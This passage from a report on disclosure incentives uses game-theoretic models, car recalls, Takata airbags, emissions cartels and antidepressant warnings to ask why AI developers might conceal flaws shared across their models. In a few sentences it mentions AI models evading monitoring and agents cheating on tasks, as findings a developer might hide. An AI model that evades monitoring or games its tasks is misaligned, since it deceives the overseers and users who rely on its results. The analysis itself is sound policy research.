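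Another friction is doubt about whether a company knows anything, which Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose that a company is equally likely to have a score of 90, 60 or 30, but has only a one-half chance of knowing which. Companies that know they have 90 or 60 reveal it. A silent company is then either ignorant, with probability 1/2 and an average score of 60, or hiding a score of 30, with probability 1/6. Customers therefore value silence at

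(1/2 × 60 + 1/6 × 30) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 52.5.

A company that knows its score is 30 gains 22.5 by passing as ignorant. If customers thought it had a 0.9 chance of knowing, they would value silence at only 37.5, and the gain would shrink to 7.5. A developer can keep customers unsure whether it knows by saying little about what it tests for. It can also make their doubt justified by not testing, but then it has nothing to conceal and its users are no safer. Outside testers remove the doubt when they tell a developer what they found and say publicly that they have done so.

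Even if customers know that a company is hiding something, they may not lower their opinion of it enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in the laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* A "sender" with private information chose whether to disclose it to a "receiver", who then had to act on what they had learned. The experimenters also asked participants what they believed about each other.

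Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had left out, at least without repeated feedback, so withholding unfavourable information made sense for senders.

A small share of trusting customers is enough to change whether a company discloses. In the first example, with free disclosure, suppose half of customers value any silent company at 60 and the other half reason correctly. The worst company then earns an average of 45 by staying silent, instead of 30. The other two still earn more by disclosing, so only the worst company profits from its customers' trust.

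The experiment leaves out rivals, reputations and professional buyers. A bank choosing an AI supplier is probably more suspicious than a laboratory participant. But if the supplier never discloses a flaw and the model's failures are hard to notice, the bank also gets little feedback showing that it should have been more sceptical.

### When one disclosure brings on others

Some industries have gone from general silence to a run of admissions. Dye and Sridharan (1995), in *Industry-Wide Disclosure Dynamics*, give two examples. When Citibank reported how many of its loans to poorer countries were in default, other banks made similar announcements. After Chambers Development took a write-off over its waste disposal arrangements, other waste management firms did the same. Dye and Sridharan see these disclosures as attempts to influence how investors value the companies.

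In the model, companies in an industry tend to receive information at the same time, but what one learns is unrelated to what the others learn. When one company discloses, investors conclude that its silent rivals probably have information too, and suspect that the information is bad. In the example above, this would be like raising customers' estimate of the chance that a company knows its score from 0.5 to 0.9, which lowers the value of silence from 52.5 to 37.5. Suppose a silent company with a score of 30 also faces an expected cover-up penalty of 10. Before its rival discloses, it gets 42.5 by staying silent and 30 by disclosing. Afterwards, it gets only 27.5 by staying silent and still gets 30 by disclosing, so it discloses.

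A shared failure mode should put even more pressure on the second company to disclose, because a rival's disclosure suggests both that the company knows something and what it knows. The model is less useful for explaining which company discloses first. In the model, companies that disclose early have news that investors welcome, or at least prefer to hearing nothing, but the first company to reveal a shared flaw may have only bad news.

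Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, reverse the assumptions. In their model, companies receive information at unrelated times, but whether it is good or bad tends to follow market conditions. A manager who wants a high share price decides when to reveal what he knows. Public news about the market is due on a later date.

Before that date, the manager has a reason to wait. He can't take back a disclosure, and good public news might lift the share price more if he has said nothing. If the public news is bad, investors mark the company down, and if his own information is now better than they fear, he reveals it at once. Good public news slows further disclosure. Bad announcements therefore cluster, while good ones don't. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Tse and Tucker that found this pattern in companies' earnings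 warnings.

The result holds only if companies could have spoken before the public news arrived. Suppose they couldn't, and the news lowers everyone's expectations by 10. The least favourable information worth disclosing is then 10 lower, but each company's information is also likely to be 10 worse, so companies are no more likely to disclose than before. If companies could have spoken earlier, those with good information have already done so. In bad conditions, more companies are still holding back poor information, and the public news leads some of them to disclose it.

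AI developers probably meet this condition, since they can test their own systems and publish before outsiders do. If the model by Acharya and colleagues applies to them, a damaging report from a government tester should prompt a group of admissions soon afterwards, and developers who expect such a report should go quiet until it appears. Acharya and colleagues call this silence before public news an "information blackout", and it occurs in their model when managers may receive their information at any time.

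These are predictions, not yet findings about AI. In the model, public news comes from outside, so it doesn't explain how a flaw known only to the developers first becomes public. The model also assumes that the manager cares only about the share price, so it leaves out customers, safety and most of the legal risk of staying silent.

Whether one company's disclosure encourages others to disclose also depends on whether concealment or disclosure is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that, under some conditions, informed parties reveal more when others do if concealment is costly, but reveal less when others do if disclosure is costly. The intuition is that an audience with several sources will probably learn the truth anyway, so a company gains little from either concealing or revealing it and tends to avoid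 whichever is costly.

A cover-up penalty can therefore lead one company after another to disclose, while an ordinary cost of disclosure tempts each company to wait for another to do it. The first-discloser penalty strengthens that temptation, because a company can avoid the penalty by disclosing second.

### Warnings that also reveal progress

A warning meant for defenders can also inform rivals. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Anthropic restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. Rivals also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had built a model able to find such vulnerabilities, and they could read a summary of its benchmark results.

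A week later OpenAI expanded its own programme that gives selected users access to models for cybersecurity work. As Ding notes, the programme had been running since February, and we can't tell from the public record whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that developers respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

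Ding's model isolates the part of this that rivals have to infer. A warning proves that a hazard is real but contains nothing else about the developer's research, and a rival then decides whether to speed up its own. The outcome depends on a few quantities:

- q is the chance that a developer with evidence of a hazard is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone the rival could still catch up with.
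- u is how likely the rival must think it is that the developer is advanced before speeding up becomes worthwhile. If speeding up earned the rival 10 against an advanced developer and nothing against any other, and cost it 4 including the extra risk of an accident, u would be 0.4.
- b is the developer's own gain from warning, through a lower risk of an accident and any outside reward.
- K_H and K_L are what the developer loses if the rival speeds up. An advanced developer loses K_H and a less advanced one K_L, which is smaller because it has less of a lead to protect.
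- C is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. The actual cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and C.

Suppose that q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, C = 5 and, at first, b = 1.4. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of developer would warn equally often. The chance that a developer who warned was advanced would then still be 0.6, above the 0.4 at which speeding up becomes worthwhile. If the rival always sped up, an advanced developer would lose 2 by warning and gain only 1.4, so it would never warn. Every warning would then come from a less advanced developer, and the rival would waste its effort by speeding up.

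The stable outcome lies between these extremes. The rival speeds up after just enough warnings to keep its belief at 0.4, where it is indifferent. Ding shows that it does so with probability b/b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8.

When the gain from warning is b = 1.4, the rival therefore speeds up after half of all warnings. An advanced developer expects to lose 1 from this, so it warns only if preparing the warning costs less than 1.4 − 1 = 0.4, which has probability 0.4/5 = 0.08. A less advanced developer expects to lose 0.5, so it warns with probability 0.9/5 = 0.18. The table compares this case with one where the gain is larger, b = 2.1.

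| | b = 1.4 | b = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an advanced developer warns | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Chance that a less advanced developer warns | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Warnings per hazard found | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Rival's belief, after a warning, that the developer is advanced | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Accelerations per hazard found | 0.06 | 0.135 |

Raising b by 50% increases warnings by 50% but more than doubles accelerations. Someone who studied only the published warnings would miss the jump in accelerations, because the mix of developers issuing warnings stays the same. In both columns, advanced developers warn less than half as often as the others, although they account for most of the hazards found in this example.

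These accelerations don't necessarily make warnings harmful. Ding assumes that an accident would hurt both companies. Without an outside reward, a developer therefore accepts the expense of a warning and the risk of a faster rival only when the protective measures lower the chance of an accident by more than the rival's acceleration raises it. Voluntary warnings then reduce the overall risk. This is no longer guaranteed if someone else rewards the developer for warning, or if a warning protects mainly the developer's own users while the faster research endangers other people.

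### When nobody warns

Complete silence is a possible equilibrium in Ding's model when b is no greater than K_L. Suppose b is 0.8. If the rival assumes that any warning comes from an advanced developer, it will speed up in response. A less advanced developer would lose 1 by warning and gain only 0.8, and an advanced one would lose even more, so neither warns. Since nobody warns, the rival never sees evidence against its assumption.

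Complete silence is impossible in the worked cases above because b is larger than K_L, so a less advanced developer with a low enough cost would warn even if the rival were certain to speed up.

Ding applies D1, a stricter game-theoretic test of whether such an equilibrium rests on reasonable beliefs. It identifies which type of developer would benefit from an unexpected warning under the widest range of responses. With b at 0.8, an advanced developer could gain only if the chance of acceleration were below 0.4, since it could lose 2. A less advanced developer with almost no cost could gain at any chance up to nearly 0.8. Under D1, the rival must therefore attribute the warning to a less advanced developer. The rival then has no reason to speed up, so developers can gain by warning, and silence is no longer an equilibrium.

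A weaker test, the intuitive criterion, does not rule out the silence. It excludes only senders who could not gain under any response, and both kinds of developer could gain if the rival didn't react. The stricter D1 test is reassuring only to the extent that real companies reason so carefully about an event they have never seen, because a rival that simply feared the worst could keep everyone quiet.

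### What a confidential channel changes

A developer might instead warn the defenders without its rival finding out. Suppose a public warning brings the developer a benefit b of 1.4, and a confidential one brings 1.2 because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced developer then gains only 0.2 more from a public warning, before any loss from acceleration. It will warn publicly only if its expected loss from acceleration is at most 0.2, which requires that the rival speed up after at most 0.2/2, or one tenth, of public warnings.

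Less advanced developers still warn publicly because they lose less from acceleration, while advanced ones divide their warnings between the two channels. By Ding's formulas, total warnings per hazard in this example rise from 0.12 to about 0.25, and accelerations fall from 0.06 to about 0.02. Public warnings rise to 0.17 because they are now less likely to provoke the rival. The rival's belief after a public warning is still 0.4.

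The more useful the channel is to the developer, the less often public warnings provoke the rival. But if the channel were worth less than 0.4 to the developer, nobody would use it and nothing would change. Ding also assumes that the channel never leaks. A developer that feared a leak would value it less. People outside the channel would still not know about the hazards reported there.

Ding's model covers only part of the problem of shared failure modes. The rival has no evidence of its own to disclose or conceal, so the model does not include joint concealment. It also leaves out customers, and therefore the common loss and the first-discloser penalty. If each company already knows that the other has found the flaw, as in the game between A and B, a warning reveals no progress to the rival, and Ding's reason for silence largely disappears.

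Whether a developer discloses a flaw matters most when its rivals will meet the same flaw later, as their models improve. The ability to evade monitoring may be such a flaw, since AISI found it more often in newer models. Cheating on tasks does not seem to follow that pattern. Google's two Gemini 4 models cheated less than its Gemini 3.8 Flash, so admitting to frequent cheating would give competitors little reason to think a developer's models were more advanced.

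### Warnings that rivals don't believe

In Ding's analysis, the rival accepts that the hazard is real because the warning comes with proof. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, drops that assumption. Two competing developers each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to share its evidence with the other. A developer could benefit if a false alarm slowed its rival, so the rival may suspect it of exaggerating.

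A developer that shares only its most alarming evidence may hope to prompt action, but it gives its rival a reason to discount everything it shares. A warning is fully credible only if the rival receiving it is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

Rivals can often verify a warning about a shared failure mode by testing their own models. If one developer reports that a certain prompt gets past its safeguards, a rival can try the prompt the same day. Verification is harder when the evidence comes from internal monitoring tools or from a model that nobody else can use. A company might then disclose a serious flaw to its rivals and get no response, because the rivals mistake the warning for a competitive move.

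The model also produces a "hysteresis trap" (the abstract's term), in which even compelling warnings don't lead to joint safety work because each developer, afraid of losing its place in the race, demands too much evidence of danger before acting. The model covers disclosure between rivals but leaves out customers, who might punish a developer for ignoring a warning that later proved correct.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build artificial general intelligence and finds that a limited disaster would probably not slow the competitors down, although some people expect an accident to succeed where warnings fail. The competitors would revise their estimates of the danger upwards, but each would still want to finish first. The disaster could even make a competitor speed up, depending on how it rates itself against its rival. A disaster would help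 only if it were severe enough to bring in new liability rules or agreements to share the winnings.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. Companies that expect to keep selling similar products side by side have more to lose from an accident and less to gain from being first, so the finding applies better to the last stage of a race than to a flaw in models already on sale.

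## Late recalls and emissions agreements among car makers

An American car maker that decides a defect makes its cars unsafe must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and recall the cars. These admissions have public dates, so researchers can check whether car makers time their recalls around those of their rivals. Competition authorities also accused car makers in 1969 and 2021 of agreeing to hold back cleaner exhaust technology.

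### Recalls that arrive together

*Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) analysed 3,117 US car recalls from 1966 to 2013 and found that 73% occurred in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls after the first. In an example given by the University of Notre Dame, Ford recalled cars with leaky fuel tank valves on August 21, 2017, and within days Honda announced a fuel tank recall and Chrysler an oil hose recall.

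To find the clusters, Mukherjee and colleagues used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Every car model has a background chance of a recall on any given day, which depends on factors such as its maker, its age and the time period. A recall by a different maker adds to that chance by an amount that fades over the following days. If a recall occurs when the background chance is 0.02 and rivals' recent recalls add 0.06, it has a 75% probability (0.06/0.08) of being a follower. The procedure alternates between sorting the recalls in this way and re-estimating the rates until the results settle. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, the procedure identified 266 leading recalls and 2,007 following ones, leaving 844 outside any cluster.

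The incentive to follow comes from the stock market. Mukherjee and colleagues report that investors penalise a leading recall by up to 67% more than a following one, which is a measured penalty for disclosing first. In the simple averages given in the appendix, leaders' shares lost 0.89% relative to their expected return, and followers' shares lost 0.22%, between the day before the announcement and five days after it. This fourfold difference is much larger than 67%, so the 67% presumably comes from estimates that adjust for other factors, such as the size of the company and of the recall.

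Both losses are also brief. Neither differs reliably from zero when measured from five days before the recall to 25 days after it. A manager who delays a recall to avoid the leader's penalty protects the share price for about a month.

A company may delay a recall to avoid even a small penalty for going first, if waiting costs it little. Suppose that recalling first costs a company 10 and recalling after a rival costs 6, that a rival has a 0.3 chance of announcing a recall this week, and that the company must recall by next week. Recalling now costs 10. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8, plus whatever the company loses by leaving the defective cars on the road for another week. It waits if that extra loss is below 1.2. Once a rival has announced a recall, the company should follow at once, because the follower's advantage shrinks with time. In this model every company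 recalls its cars eventually, so the harm to the public comes from the delay.

### Why clusters don't prove delay

Mukherjee and colleagues did not observe when each company learned of its defect. They inferred delay from the timing of the announcements, but other explanations fit the same pattern. One company's recall may prompt engineers at other companies to inspect their own models, which would be a benefit of disclosure. A burst of press coverage or regulatory pressure could also push several makers to act in the same few weeks.

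The clusters are also less dense than the 73% suggests. The 266 clusters of 34 days together cover about half of the 48 years, so about half of all recalls would fall within them even if makers had spread their recalls evenly.

Most clusters don't involve a shared failure mode. The appendix sorts recalls by component, such as brakes or steering, and only 81 of the 266 clusters had a follower with a defect in the same component as the leader's. None of the five clusters that began with an airbag recall did. Followers with a defect in the same component escaped slightly more of the leader's penalty than other followers, by about 0.04 percentage points of share value. The study is therefore better evidence that companies avoid being alone in the news than that they jointly conceal a common flaw.

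Ball told the Kelley School of Business at Indiana University that 31% of Toyota's recalls triggered a cluster, compared with 5% to 9% for other makers, and concluded that companies prefer to hide behind a rival with an excellent reputation. But other makers also have good reason to check their own cars when an unusually careful maker issues a recall. Ball allows that the delays may be unconscious.

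Knowing when each company first learned of its defect would help to settle the question. Mukherjee and colleagues want NHTSA to require that date for every recall and publish it in a searchable database. Anyone could then see how long a car maker had waited, and whether it had acted only after a rival did. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees recalls of drugs and medical devices, already requires such dates.

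The proposal is a smaller change than it sounds, because makers must already file a chronology of the events behind each recall. NHTSA publishes these only as free text. *The Recall Decision Exposed* (Astvansh, Ball and Josefy, 2022) turned them into data, for which 12 research assistants spent four months working through 82,785 files. The data cover 2,120 recalls by 27 makers between 2009 and 2018. The average time from awareness of the problem to recall ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki, and individual General Motors recalls took from 5 days to more than seven years. Recalls took longer when NHTSA had forced them and when they covered more vehicles. A senior NHTSA official told the researchers that the agency did not use the chronologies because they were too long and unstructured.

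Awareness dates are reliable only if companies report them honestly. Astvansh and colleagues compared the dates with customers' complaints to NHTSA and found an earlier complaint about the same defect for only 21 recalls, or 1%. This is reassuring about defects that customers had noticed, but the comparison would not reveal whether a company had found a problem in its own laboratory and reported a later date.

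### The Takata airbags

A defect in airbags made by the Japanese supplier Takata affected a dozen car makers. The inflator, which uses a chemical propellant to fill the airbag in a crash, could burst and spray metal fragments at the people in the car. Consumer Reports counts 27 deaths, more than 400 injuries and 67 million recalled airbags in the United States.

Takata knew about problems with its inflators before the car makers did. According to its admissions in the Justice Department's January 2017 announcement, *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion*, it knew from about 2000 that some inflators did not meet the car makers' specifications and some had ruptured in tests. It gave the car makers false reports that left out ruptures and continued to withhold accurate data after people had died. Prosecutors treated the car makers as victims of this fraud, and $850 million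 of the $1 billion penalty went to a fund for their recall costs.

The makers learned of the defect in stages. In 2004 an inflator ruptured in a Honda in Alabama, and both Honda and Takata told NHTSA that it was an anomaly (Borris, *NHTSA's Historical Timeline of Events Regarding Takata Inflator Ruptures*, 2015). After four more ruptures, Honda announced the first recall in November 2008. It covered only 3,940 cars in the United States, because Takata had blamed propellant mishandled during six weeks of production at one plant. Honda repeatedly expanded the recall as airbags burst in cars it had not covered, and by the end of 2011 it included more than a million vehicles. The dates below come from Borris and from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2015).

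| Date | What happened | How car makers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Takata blamed a brief handling error | Honda recalled 3,940 US cars |
| April 2013 | Takata reported a defect in some passenger airbags | Honda, Toyota, Nissan and Mazda recalled cars the same day, and BMW did in May |
| June 2014 | NHTSA asked makers to collect inflators from hot, humid regions | Seven makers began regional campaigns within ten days, and Mitsubishi and Subaru joined by August |
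| November 2014 | NHTSA called for a national recall of driver airbags, which Takata refused | Ford and Chrysler began national recalls in December |
| May 2015 | Takata acknowledged a nationwide defect | Chrysler, BMW, Ford, Mitsubishi, Subaru and GM announced new or wider recalls within ten days |

For more than four years after Honda's first recall, no other maker recalled cars for Takata inflators. The narrow explanation, six weeks of bad propellant in Honda's airbags, helps to account for this. It made a shared failure mode look specific to Honda, so other makers had little reason to suspect their own airbags.

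Takata or the regulator prompted each later wave of recalls, rather than one car maker following another. A rupture in a Ford in North Carolina, outside the humid regions, led NHTSA to demand a national recall of driver airbags. Takata refused, and in February 2015 NHTSA began fining it $14,000 a day for not complying with the agency's demands for information. Borris credits the agency's "continued urging" for Takata's admission that May. The fine was tiny for a company of Takata's size, so the wider investigation and the mounting injuries probably mattered more.

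How much the car makers knew is still disputed. Plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that Honda, Toyota, Nissan, Ford and BMW knew the airbags were dangerous and kept using them because they were cheap, according to Michigan Public's *Attorneys* (2017). By March 2018 six makers had agreed to settle owners' claims for more than $1.2 billion in total (Daily Sabah, 2018), but a settlement doesn't establish what a company knew. The evidence about Honda's reporting is firmer. In November 2014 Honda acknowledged that it had failed to tell NHTSA about 1,729 claims of deaths and injuries in its vehicles, some of which involved Takata airbags, and NHTSA fined it $70 million. The record therefore proves concealment by a supplier and a serious reporting failure by one maker, but not joint concealment by the makers, either by agreement or by parallel silence.

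### When Volkswagen's scandal reached BMW and Mercedes

In September 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that reduced pollution during official tests but not on the road. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, found that the scandal also hurt rival German makers. American buyers valued these rivals' cars at an average of $2,057 less, and the rivals' annual sales fell by 34.6%.

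An earlier version of the paper by Bachmann and colleagues estimates that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost about 105,000 sales worth $5.2 billion. It attributes the decline mostly to damage to their reputation and partly to a move away from diesel cars. Some buyers left Volkswagen for the other German makers, but too few to make up for these losses. Internet searches and the tone of Twitter posts support the reputation explanation.

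These effects are large compared with the share-price losses of around 1% that Barnett and King found after chemical accidents, although sales and share prices measure different things. They also come from one scandal among makers with an unusually strong shared identity. The estimates rely partly on comparing how sales changed at different groups of makers. If Japanese or American makers gained customers who avoided German cars, that comparison would overstate the German makers' loss, and some rivals would have profited from the scandal.

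The result weakens the assumption that companies will expose flaws found only in a rival's product. In the earlier example with A and B, B could gain by exposing a flaw that only A's model had. But if B would win 3 in business from A and lose 5 because customers came to distrust both companies, it would do better to say nothing. B's incentive therefore depends on which companies customers group together, and in Volkswagen's case customers grouped car makers by country.

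### Agreements to hold back cleaner exhausts

Unlike recall clusters, which can occur without any agreement, the two emissions cases concerned agreements between companies. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. It alleged that since 1953 the companies had conspired not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control equipment. They had allegedly shared their patents and agreed to install new devices only on common dates, so that no company would get ahead. The case ended that autumn in a settlement that prohibited such agreements, but the companies admitted nothing and the evidence was never tested at trial.

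The European case concerned a system that injects a urea solution called AdBlue into a diesel car's exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings to develop these systems. In *Case AT.40178* (2021), the European Commission formally found that from June 2009 to October 2014 they coordinated tank sizes and the distance a car could travel between refills. They also exchanged information about how much AdBlue they assumed their cars would use.

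According to Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory*, this was illegal because the companies could have competed to clean exhausts better than the law required but agreed not to. Each could then sell a car with a small tank without fearing that a rival would advertise a cleaner car.

The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) reports that Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. Volkswagen also applied for leniency, a reduced punishment for participants who come forward. BMW disputes the agreement's practical effect, saying in BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that its tanks were always well above the agreed sizes and that the Commission recognised this.

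These agreements held back technology, which is different from hiding a defect. According to the Commission's press release, republished by EACCNY, the Commission found no sign that the companies had coordinated the use of software to cheat emissions tests, and it did not decide whether their cars met the legal standards. The agreement would have been illegal even if the cars met every requirement.

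Holding back technology can nevertheless have a similar effect to concealment. Customers learn that a car is dirtier than it needs to be when a rival sells a cleaner one. If all the makers agree not to offer a cleaner car, customers can't make that comparison, so the unravelling that would expose the weaker products can't begin.

### From cars to AI models

An AI developer has the same reason as a car maker to let a rival admit a problem first, but it may be able to fix the problem without admitting it. Car owners usually have to bring a recalled vehicle to a garage, so the maker must tell them about the defect. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can retrain or replace it without the customer doing anything. Researchers then have no recall date to study.

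The car makers that Takata supplied had to rely on its test data. The leading AI developers test their own models, so they could less easily blame a supplier for withholding information. Companies that build products on another developer's model are closer to the car makers' position. AI developers can also often check a rival's warning on their own models the same day. By contrast, the joint programme that Honda, Toyota, Ford and other makers set up in December 2014 to test Takata's inflators had not tested any by the following May.

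Developers may decide whether to run such a test based on the explanation that comes with the warning. A developer that found its agents cheating might blame an error in a single training run, much as Takata blamed six weeks of production. Rivals that accepted this explanation would have no reason to look for the flaw in their own models, even if the real cause were a training method that all developers use.

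The date on which a company became aware of a problem would also be harder to define for AI. An inflator that bursts has clearly failed, but a model's tendency to cheat may appear in 1% of runs on one test and 20% on another. A company could argue that it did not "know" of the problem until the rate became serious. A workable rule would have to tie the date to a recorded event, such as the first internal test in which the behaviour appeared. Even then, a company could avoid having a date to report by not running the test.

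The AI equivalent of the emissions agreements would be an agreement to limit effort, for example by not testing or monitoring models more thoroughly than the law requires. No such agreement among AI developers is publicly known. Companies that made one would have fewer known flaws to conceal, and investigators who searched only for hidden test results would probably miss the agreement.

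## Side effects and toxic hazards common to a whole product class

A shared flaw can go unnoticed even when no company is hiding it, because each company may have too little data to see it. Drug makers face this problem when several sell medicines that work the same way and have the same rare side effect. In 1972, by contrast, the chemical companies that made vinyl chloride had seen evidence that it caused cancer in animals, and they promised one another to keep that evidence confidential.

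### A signal that looks like noise

In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combined the results of 24 trials of antidepressants in about 4,400 children and adolescents. According to *Suicide in pediatrics*, a medical review, about 4% of the patients on a drug became suicidal in the first months of treatment, compared with 2% of those on a placebo. None of the patients died by suicide.

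The trials covered nine drugs. The table below shows roughly what one company could have seen, assuming patients were divided evenly among trials and drugs and between drug and placebo. The last column is the probability that a gap this wide would appear by chance if the drugs had no effect.

| Data | Patients in each group | Suicidal patients, drug and placebo | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
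| One trial | 92 | 4 and 2 | about 0.4 |
| All trials of one drug | 244 | 10 and 5 | about 0.2 |
| All trials of all drugs | 2,200 | 88 and 44 | about 0.0001 |

A company that saw four cases against two could honestly attribute the difference to chance. In the real trials, none of the 23 sponsored by companies showed a statistically significant increase on its own. The one trial that did was publicly funded, and its estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been anything from almost no increase to a twentyfold one.

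Companies had recorded suicidal behaviour under different labels in their trials, so the FDA had specialists at Columbia University reclassify the events without knowing which patients had taken a drug. FDA analysts then estimated the risk in each trial and combined the estimates. The drugs roughly doubled the risk, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

But a company with several trials of one drug can combine their results itself. The FDA began its review after an analysis of GlaxoSmithKline's drug paroxetine found a significant increase in suicidal behaviour. In June 2004 New York's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had run at least five paroxetine trials in young people and published only one. GlaxoSmithKline denied wrongdoing and settled for $2.5 million. A maker can therefore plausibly claim that it couldn't distinguish the effect from noise in a single trial,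 but the claim is much less plausible if it had already combined its trials.

AI developers have even less reason to rely on that defence for laboratory tests, since they can repeat a test thousands of times at little cost. The defence is more plausible for rare incidents among customers, because each developer sees only the incidents involving its own customers.

### One warning for every maker

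On October 15, 2004, the FDA ordered every antidepressant maker to put a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind, on the packaging. A class-wide warning should remove the penalty for disclosing a problem first, because the company that reports it gets the same label as its rivals.

Removing the penalty may not be enough to end joint silence. In the earlier game between A and B, silence would still be stable if the chance of exposure were below one third, so a class-wide warning helps only if outsiders are fairly likely to find the flaw.

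The penalty also disappears only if the regulator acts quickly. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients* recounts that Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned against paroxetine for under-18s in 2003, after GlaxoSmithKline reported safety concerns. The committee advised against most similar drugs later that year, and the American order covering the whole class came in the autumn of 2004. GlaxoSmithKline's drug was therefore the only one with a warning for months in Britain, and it took longer for all American makers to carry the same warning.

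Not every regulator treated the drugs alike. HealthDay's *Antidepressants May Be Tied to Modest Suicide Risk in Children* reports that British authorities advised against all antidepressants for young people except Prozac. This exemption rewards a company whose data are better than its rivals', so it can start the unravelling that a shared flaw usually prevents. The American warning gave no such reward. Regulators have to trade off getting companies to report bad news without fear against getting the safest company to prove its advantage.

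*Antidepressants and Suicide Risk*, another review, describes a study that bears on whether the drugs deserved equal treatment. Schneeweiss and colleagues studied 287,543 adults who had started taking antidepressants. Rates of suicidal behaviour ranged from 4.4 to 9.1 per thousand patients per year, but the main types of drug carried similar risks, and the researchers supported the FDA's decision. The study offers only indirect support for a warning about children, because it included only adults and compared users of one antidepressant with users of another.

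A warning can also do harm. Doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people after the warning, and *Too Many Avoidable Suicides* attributes a rise in completed suicides to the warning. That claim is contested because many other things affect suicide rates, but the American Psychiatric Association had feared a similar outcome, and the committee that recommended the warning was not unanimous. None of this evidence tests whether drug makers report side effects sooner when they expect a class-wide warning.

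### Trials that nobody published

Antidepressants looked more effective in medical journals than in the FDA's reviews. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the two for 74 trials in adults, covering 12 drugs and 12,564 patients. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared with a positive slant, and only three appeared in line with the FDA's judgment. A journal reader would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged only 51% positive.

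The drugs also looked about a third more effective than they were, with the exaggeration ranging from 11% to 69% across all 12. Parallel silence would produce this pattern, since a company that alone published its failed trials would make its drug look worse than competing drugs with the same record. But Turner and colleagues could not tell how often companies had withheld trials and how often journals had rejected them. The study also does not directly measure hidden side effects, because the missing trials concerned whether the drugs worked.

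Reporting has been better for newer antidepressants than for the older drugs. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that all 15 positive trials of the newer drugs, and 7 of 15 negative ones, had been published with conclusions that matched the FDA's. The other 8 negative trials were either unpublished or misreported.

Companies must also report side effects found after a drug goes on sale. In the United States, they have 15 days to tell the FDA about any side effect that is both serious and unexpected. Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic (2015) examined about 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014 and found that roughly 10% were late. Reports involving a death were late slightly more often than the rest. A company may need time to gather medical records, so delay does not prove concealment, but that explanation would also apply when the patient survived.

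### Makers that may not warn alone

American law stops generic drug makers from strengthening a warning on their own, because a generic's label must match that of the brand-name drug it copies. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), two women had taken generic metoclopramide, a stomach medicine, for years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a disorder that causes involuntary movements. They sued the makers under state law for failing to warn them adequately. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law blocked the claims, because the makers could not lawfully have changed their labels independently.

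The makers could have asked the FDA to change the label for everyone, and the FDA argued that they had a duty to do so. The majority held that this made no difference, because asking would have helped the women only if the FDA had then agreed. Two years earlier, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court had let a patient sue a brand-name maker, which is allowed to add a warning before seeking approval.

Under the same-label rule, generic drugs must carry the same warnings as the brand-name drug. No generic maker can have a worse label than its rivals for long, so the label itself doesn't put the first company to disclose a side effect at a disadvantage. After *Mensing*, the rule also removed most of the threat of lawsuits over inadequate warnings. Generic makers still had to report side effects they noticed, but they had less to lose by not looking for them. The FDA proposed letting generic makers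 update their own labels in 2013, but withdrew the proposal in 2018.

### Six million reports out of sight

A company can report a hazard to the regulator without anyone else finding out. In the United States, makers of medical devices normally report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA one by one, and the FDA publishes the reports in MAUDE, a database that doctors and researchers search for signs of safety problems. From 1997 the FDA let some makers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead, and for most of the programme it did not publish those summaries.

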